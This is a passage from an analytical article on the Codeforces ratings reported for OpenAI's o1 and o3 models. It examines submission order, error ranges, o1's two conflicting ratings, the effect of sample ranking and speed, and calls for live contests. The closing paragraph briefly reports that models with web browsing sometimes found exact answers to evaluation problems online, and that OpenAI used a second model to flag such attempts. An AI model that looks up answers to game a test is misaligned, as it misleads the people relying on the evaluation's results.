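| Division of the contests | 1,122 | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Chance, averaged over eight contests | 349 | MiniMax-M2 |
| Chance, in a single contest | 1,348 | DeepSeek v3.1 |

If a model writes eight programs and three are right, its penalty depends on which ones it happens to submit first. Wang's team dealt with this by averaging over all possible orders. With N programs of which k are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is

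(N − k) / (k + 1)

which gives 1.25 for three correct programs out of eight, a loss of about 62 points on that problem.

These are the largest differences that Zheng's team found, and typical ones were smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the order of submissions changed the rating by 17 to 70 points on average, depending on the number of attempts. Kimi K2's average varied by only 29 points between runs. The team also used just two contests per division, generated many of the tests with a language model, and did not include o1. Still, the problem also appears in developers' own figures. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model and later 1530 for what Zheng's team describe as the same version.

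The figures from Quan's team allow a rough guess at the error range missing from OpenAI's 1673. For most of their models, the rating varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points. Averaging over many contests reduces the uncertainty by the square root of their number, which is how they got it down to about 50 points with 54 contests. With twelve contests it would be

300 / √12 ≈ 87  to  500 / √12 ≈ 144

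Doubling these figures gives the usual 95% range. At the low end of these figures, o1's rating would lie between about 1500 and 1850, or from the low 80s to the 94th percentile of active users. At the high end, it would lie between about 1385 and 1960, roughly the 74th to the 96th percentile. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because OpenAI fitted one rating to all its contests instead of averaging separate ratings, and Quan's team mixed easy and hard divisions, which widened the spread of its results. But the calculation covers only chance, not any shift from the choice of contests, the prompt or the thinking time, and more contests of the same kind would not remove such a shift.

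## How does o1's result compare with the ratings reported for o3 and later models?

On 20 December 2024, three months after the o1 launch, OpenAI announced o3 and gave its Codeforces rating as 2727. In February 2025, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported a rating of 2724 for an early version of o3, which put it in the 99.8th percentile, and estimated that it would rank among the top 200 active contestants worldwide. On the 2024 list of 89,352 active users, about 180 people would rank above o3 at that percentile, compared with about 9,800 above o1. A commentator quoted in Zvi's *o3, Oh My* similarly equated 2727 with the 175th-best human.

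By the Elo formula, the odds of o3 finishing ahead of o1 are

10^((2724 − 1673) / 400) ≈ 424

to one. Those odds are only as good as the two ratings, and by then OpenAI had published more than one rating for o1.

### o1's second rating

OpenAI measured all the results below. o1 pro mode is a version of o1 that spends more computation on each answer.

| Date | o1 | o1 pro mode | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
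| 12 September 2024 | 1673 (89th percentile) | – | – |
| Early December 2024 | 89th percentile | 90th percentile | – |
| 20 December 2024 | 1891 | – | 2727 |
| February 2025 | 1673 (89th percentile) | – | 2724 (99.8th percentile) |
| June 2025 | – | 1707 | 2517 at medium effort |

The 1891 rating for o1 appeared on a chart in the livestream that announced o3. Willison (2024) recorded the chart's figures in *Live blog*. A speaker gives the same number in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, a machine transcript of the broadcast, but doesn't explain why the rating had changed. Codeforces users noticed the change within hours. Under a post by Qingyu, one asked why o1 was no longer at 1673, and others guessed that the figure belonged to o1-ioi, o1 pro mode or some other variant.

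The 1891 rating can't be o1-ioi's launch rating, which was 1807. It doesn't fit pro mode well either. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI releases $200 ChatGPT Pro* reports that pro mode reached only the 90th percentile in early December, and 1891 would be close to the 94th. OpenAI later gave o1-pro a rating of 1707, which is consistent with the 90th percentile.

An improvement in the model seems unlikely to explain the 218-point jump in o1's rating. On 17 December, OpenAI (2024) released what it called "a new post-trained version" of o1, meaning that it had repeated or extended the last stage of training. The announcement has no Codeforces result, but the new version's other scores were close to those of the version from early December. It solved 79.2% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics exam, against 78% for the earlier version, and scored 75.7% against 76% on a test of graduate-level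 science. Such a large jump in programming alone would be surprising, and Luo and colleagues' outside test doesn't show one. They put the new version, at low effort, 333 points above o1-preview, while OpenAI's September figures had put o1 415 points above o1-preview.

It seems more likely that OpenAI had changed the test conditions. Another chart in the livestream showed o1 scoring 83.3% on AIME, which is exactly its September score for a majority vote among 64 answers. A single answer had scored 74.4%. So OpenAI was showing o1 with extra computation on at least one chart, and may have done the same for Codeforces. However, o1-preview and o1-mini kept their old ratings of 1258 and 1650, so OpenAI evidently hadn't rerun everything under new conditions, and the evidence remains inconclusive.

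OpenAI continued to use both ratings for o1, 1891 and 1673. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, matched o1 on Codeforces at medium effort. o3-mini's rating at that setting in the December chart was 1997, which is roughly level with 1891 but 324 points above 1673. The February paper used 1673 again. o3 is far ahead of o1 on either rating, though the odds in its favour fall from 424 to one to about 123 to one when both models' ratings are taken from the December chart.

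### How much of o3's lead came from choosing among samples

The o3 rating reflects both the model and a learned scoring function, which chose up to ten submissions per problem from 1,162 candidates. OpenAI's paper reports no such selection step for o1 on Codeforces.

The paper does give the number of correct candidates for each problem, so anyone can estimate what the ranking added. If k of the 1,162 programs are correct, then ten picked at random will include a correct one with a probability of about

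1 − (1 − k/1162)^10

Problem 1975D, for example, is rated 1700, close to o1's own rating. Only nine of o3's candidates were correct, so ten submissions chosen at random would have included a correct one less than 8% of the time. With ranking, the fourth submission passed, so the problem counts as solved.

The totals below for random selection are the sums of these probabilities over all 102 problems. The first row comes from applying the Elo formula to the problems' ratings.

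| | Problems solved, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Human contestant rated 1673, expected | about 31 |
| o3, one program picked at random per problem | about 46 |
| o3, ten programs picked at random per problem | about 62 |
| o3, ten programs picked by ranking | 73 |

Ranking therefore let o3 solve about eleven more problems, most of them hard ones worth many points, which must have raised its rating considerably. But even with one unranked program per problem, o3 would have solved about 50% more problems than a human at o1's level. The comparison favors o3 somewhat, since the human has to do everything within two or three hours, but ranking still seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

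The results for o1-ioi point the same way. The public-test filter took its rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full selection strategy raised it to 2214. For the IOI, that strategy had three main parts:

- The model wrote random test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
- The system scored each group using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests.
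- It submitted the best program from the best group, and marked that group down before choosing again.

Altogether, selection raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, enough to make it about a ten-to-one favorite over the same model without selection. If o1 had gained as much, its rating would have been about 2080, and o3 would have led it by about 644 points, which corresponds to odds of about 41 to one in o3's favor. This adjustment is crude because o3 already runs its programs on the public examples while it reasons, and o3's own method included some of what OpenAI had to add to o1-ioi by hand.

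OpenAI writes in the paper that o3 does not depend on "coding-specific test-time strategies defined by humans". The model learned useful habits in training. On problems where an answer is hard to check, for example, it often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares the two programs' outputs. The claim is literally compatible with using a learned scoring function to rank o3's answers, because nobody wrote the ranking rules by hand and the technique isn't specific to code. In September 2024, OpenAI had used such a function to rank 1,000 of o1's answers to each AIME problem, which raised its score from 74% to 93%. Still, the paper mentions the 1,162 samples only in its appendix, so someone who reads just the main text could easily take 2724 for o3's rating without the extra samples and ranking.

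The 2024 IOI problems allow a fairer comparison in one respect, because both systems selected their submissions from a larger pool of candidates. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, choosing its 50 submissions per problem from 10,000 candidates for each subtask. A later version of o3 scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal, with the same submission limit and about 1,000 candidates per problem. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which o3 had spent the most computation, without the elaborate selection strategy used for o1-ioi.

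### Could speed alone have earned 2727?

In December 2024, Codeforces users knew the rating but none of these details. The day after the announcement, the user raoxj suggested that a model might earn 2727 even if it couldn't solve problems rated close to that. A human usually solves the hardest problems late, when they are worth much less, while a model that answers immediately gets nearly full points for every problem it can solve.

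To test the idea, raoxj took eight recent rounds that counted for Division 1 and found the score of the contestant in each whose performance was closest to 2727. raoxj then calculated how many problems a model would need to solve to match that score if it solved them in order, within the first minute and at the first attempt. In the Division 1 edition of Round 990, for instance, a model could average the required 2492 points by always solving the first two problems and solving the third, rated only 2100, 83% of the time.

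The last problem needed was rated between 2100 and 2400 in all three Division 1-only rounds, and up to 2500 in the combined rounds. Allowing one failed submission per problem raised the required chances but did not change the list of problems. raoxj still thought such a result would be extremely impressive, but "quite different from having a chance at solving 2700-rated problems".

The calculation shows what instant answers could have earned under OpenAI's scoring if the company had given them full credit. According to the February paper, OpenAI instead based o3's main rating on the median score of the humans who solved the same problem. The paper also compares solve rates, which ignore speed, and finds that these too would put o3 in the top 200. Solve rates are also an imperfect measure, because humans run out of time and the model did not. Even so, the very best human contestants solved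 more than 85% of the problems they faced, compared with 72% for o3.

o3 did solve some very hard problems. The twelve test contests contain 32 problems rated 2800 or above, and o3 solved nine of them, including one rated 3400. That was no fluke of sampling, as about one in eight of its candidates for that problem was correct. At the same time, it missed a problem rated 2000 from a Division 1 round in March 2024, for which only one candidate in 1,162 was right, and another rated 2500 for which none was. The table appears to show two more easy failures, rated 1900 and 2000. Both are the last problems of their rounds and come straight after problems rated 3500, so those ratings are probably wrong.

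One commenter under Qingyu's post also asked how o3 could get through a three-hour round when o1-pro, which was much faster, already took about three minutes to answer a query. Someone replied that the work must run in parallel. The paper confirms that o3 can write all its candidate solutions at once, so the time needed depends mainly on how many chips are available. A result obtained that way is weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber would get. Several commenters who were paying for o1 doubted even its rating, and one had seen it fail to solve the second problem in many Division 2 rounds.

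### Calls for a live test

Many in the same discussion said they would believe the rating only after a live contest. di_z then formally asked Codeforces to work with OpenAI to enter its models in live rounds. Under this proposal, an OpenAI engineer would give the model the problem statements, submit its code, and publish a screen recording afterwards. di_z also asked Codeforces to create special accounts for AI systems and exclude them when calculating human ratings.

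A live round would settle the question of contamination better than any search of the training data, because the problems would not yet be public. The time limit and scoring would also be fixed in advance. OpenAI's paper partly met the request by listing the problems o3 had solved, but the company still had not run the test in public. The only evidence from live rounds was anecdotal. One user recalled that somebody had tried o1-pro in a recent contest, where it solved problems E and F, and another added that it had failed B after multiple attempts.

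### The ratings after o3's release

When it released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that o3 had set a new best result on Codeforces. The 2724 rating came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, which may not have been the same version that OpenAI released.

OpenAI published more useful figures in June with o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* both report that, with one pass at each problem, o3-pro was rated 2748, o3 at medium effort 2517 and o1-pro 1707. The o3 rating is about 200 points below its headline rating and comes from a setting closer to everyday use, though it's unclear how much of the difference came from lower effort and how much from not using ranked submissions.

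These figures put o3 810 points above o1-pro, which implies odds of about 106 to one in o3's favor. They may be the closest to a like-for-like comparison between the two generations, since both come from the same table and follow a one-pass rule. However, o1-pro was using extra computation and o3 was not, which if anything understates the improvement. o1-pro's rating of 1707 also matches the 90th percentile from December 2024 so well that OpenAI may have carried it over from an older test. "One pass" can also refer to different rules. For a separate reliability test, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* had counted each submission as the worst of four programs, which would give the same model a lower rating.

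OpenAI's December chart put o3-mini between 1697 and 2073, depending on reasoning effort. LiveCodeBench Pro, an independent test from June 2025, gave it an overall rating of 1777, which is within that range.

Tools make later ratings even harder to compare with o1's. With access to a terminal and a search engine, o3 and o4-mini at high effort can reportedly exceed 2700. A terminal lets a model test its programs, as any contestant would, but in a simulated contest a search engine could let it find the solutions, which are already online. OpenAI acknowledged in its April 2025 announcement that models with browsing sometimes find exact answers. In its own browsing tests, it blocked certain websites, used a second model to check for suspicious behaviour, and counted any flagged attempt as wrong.
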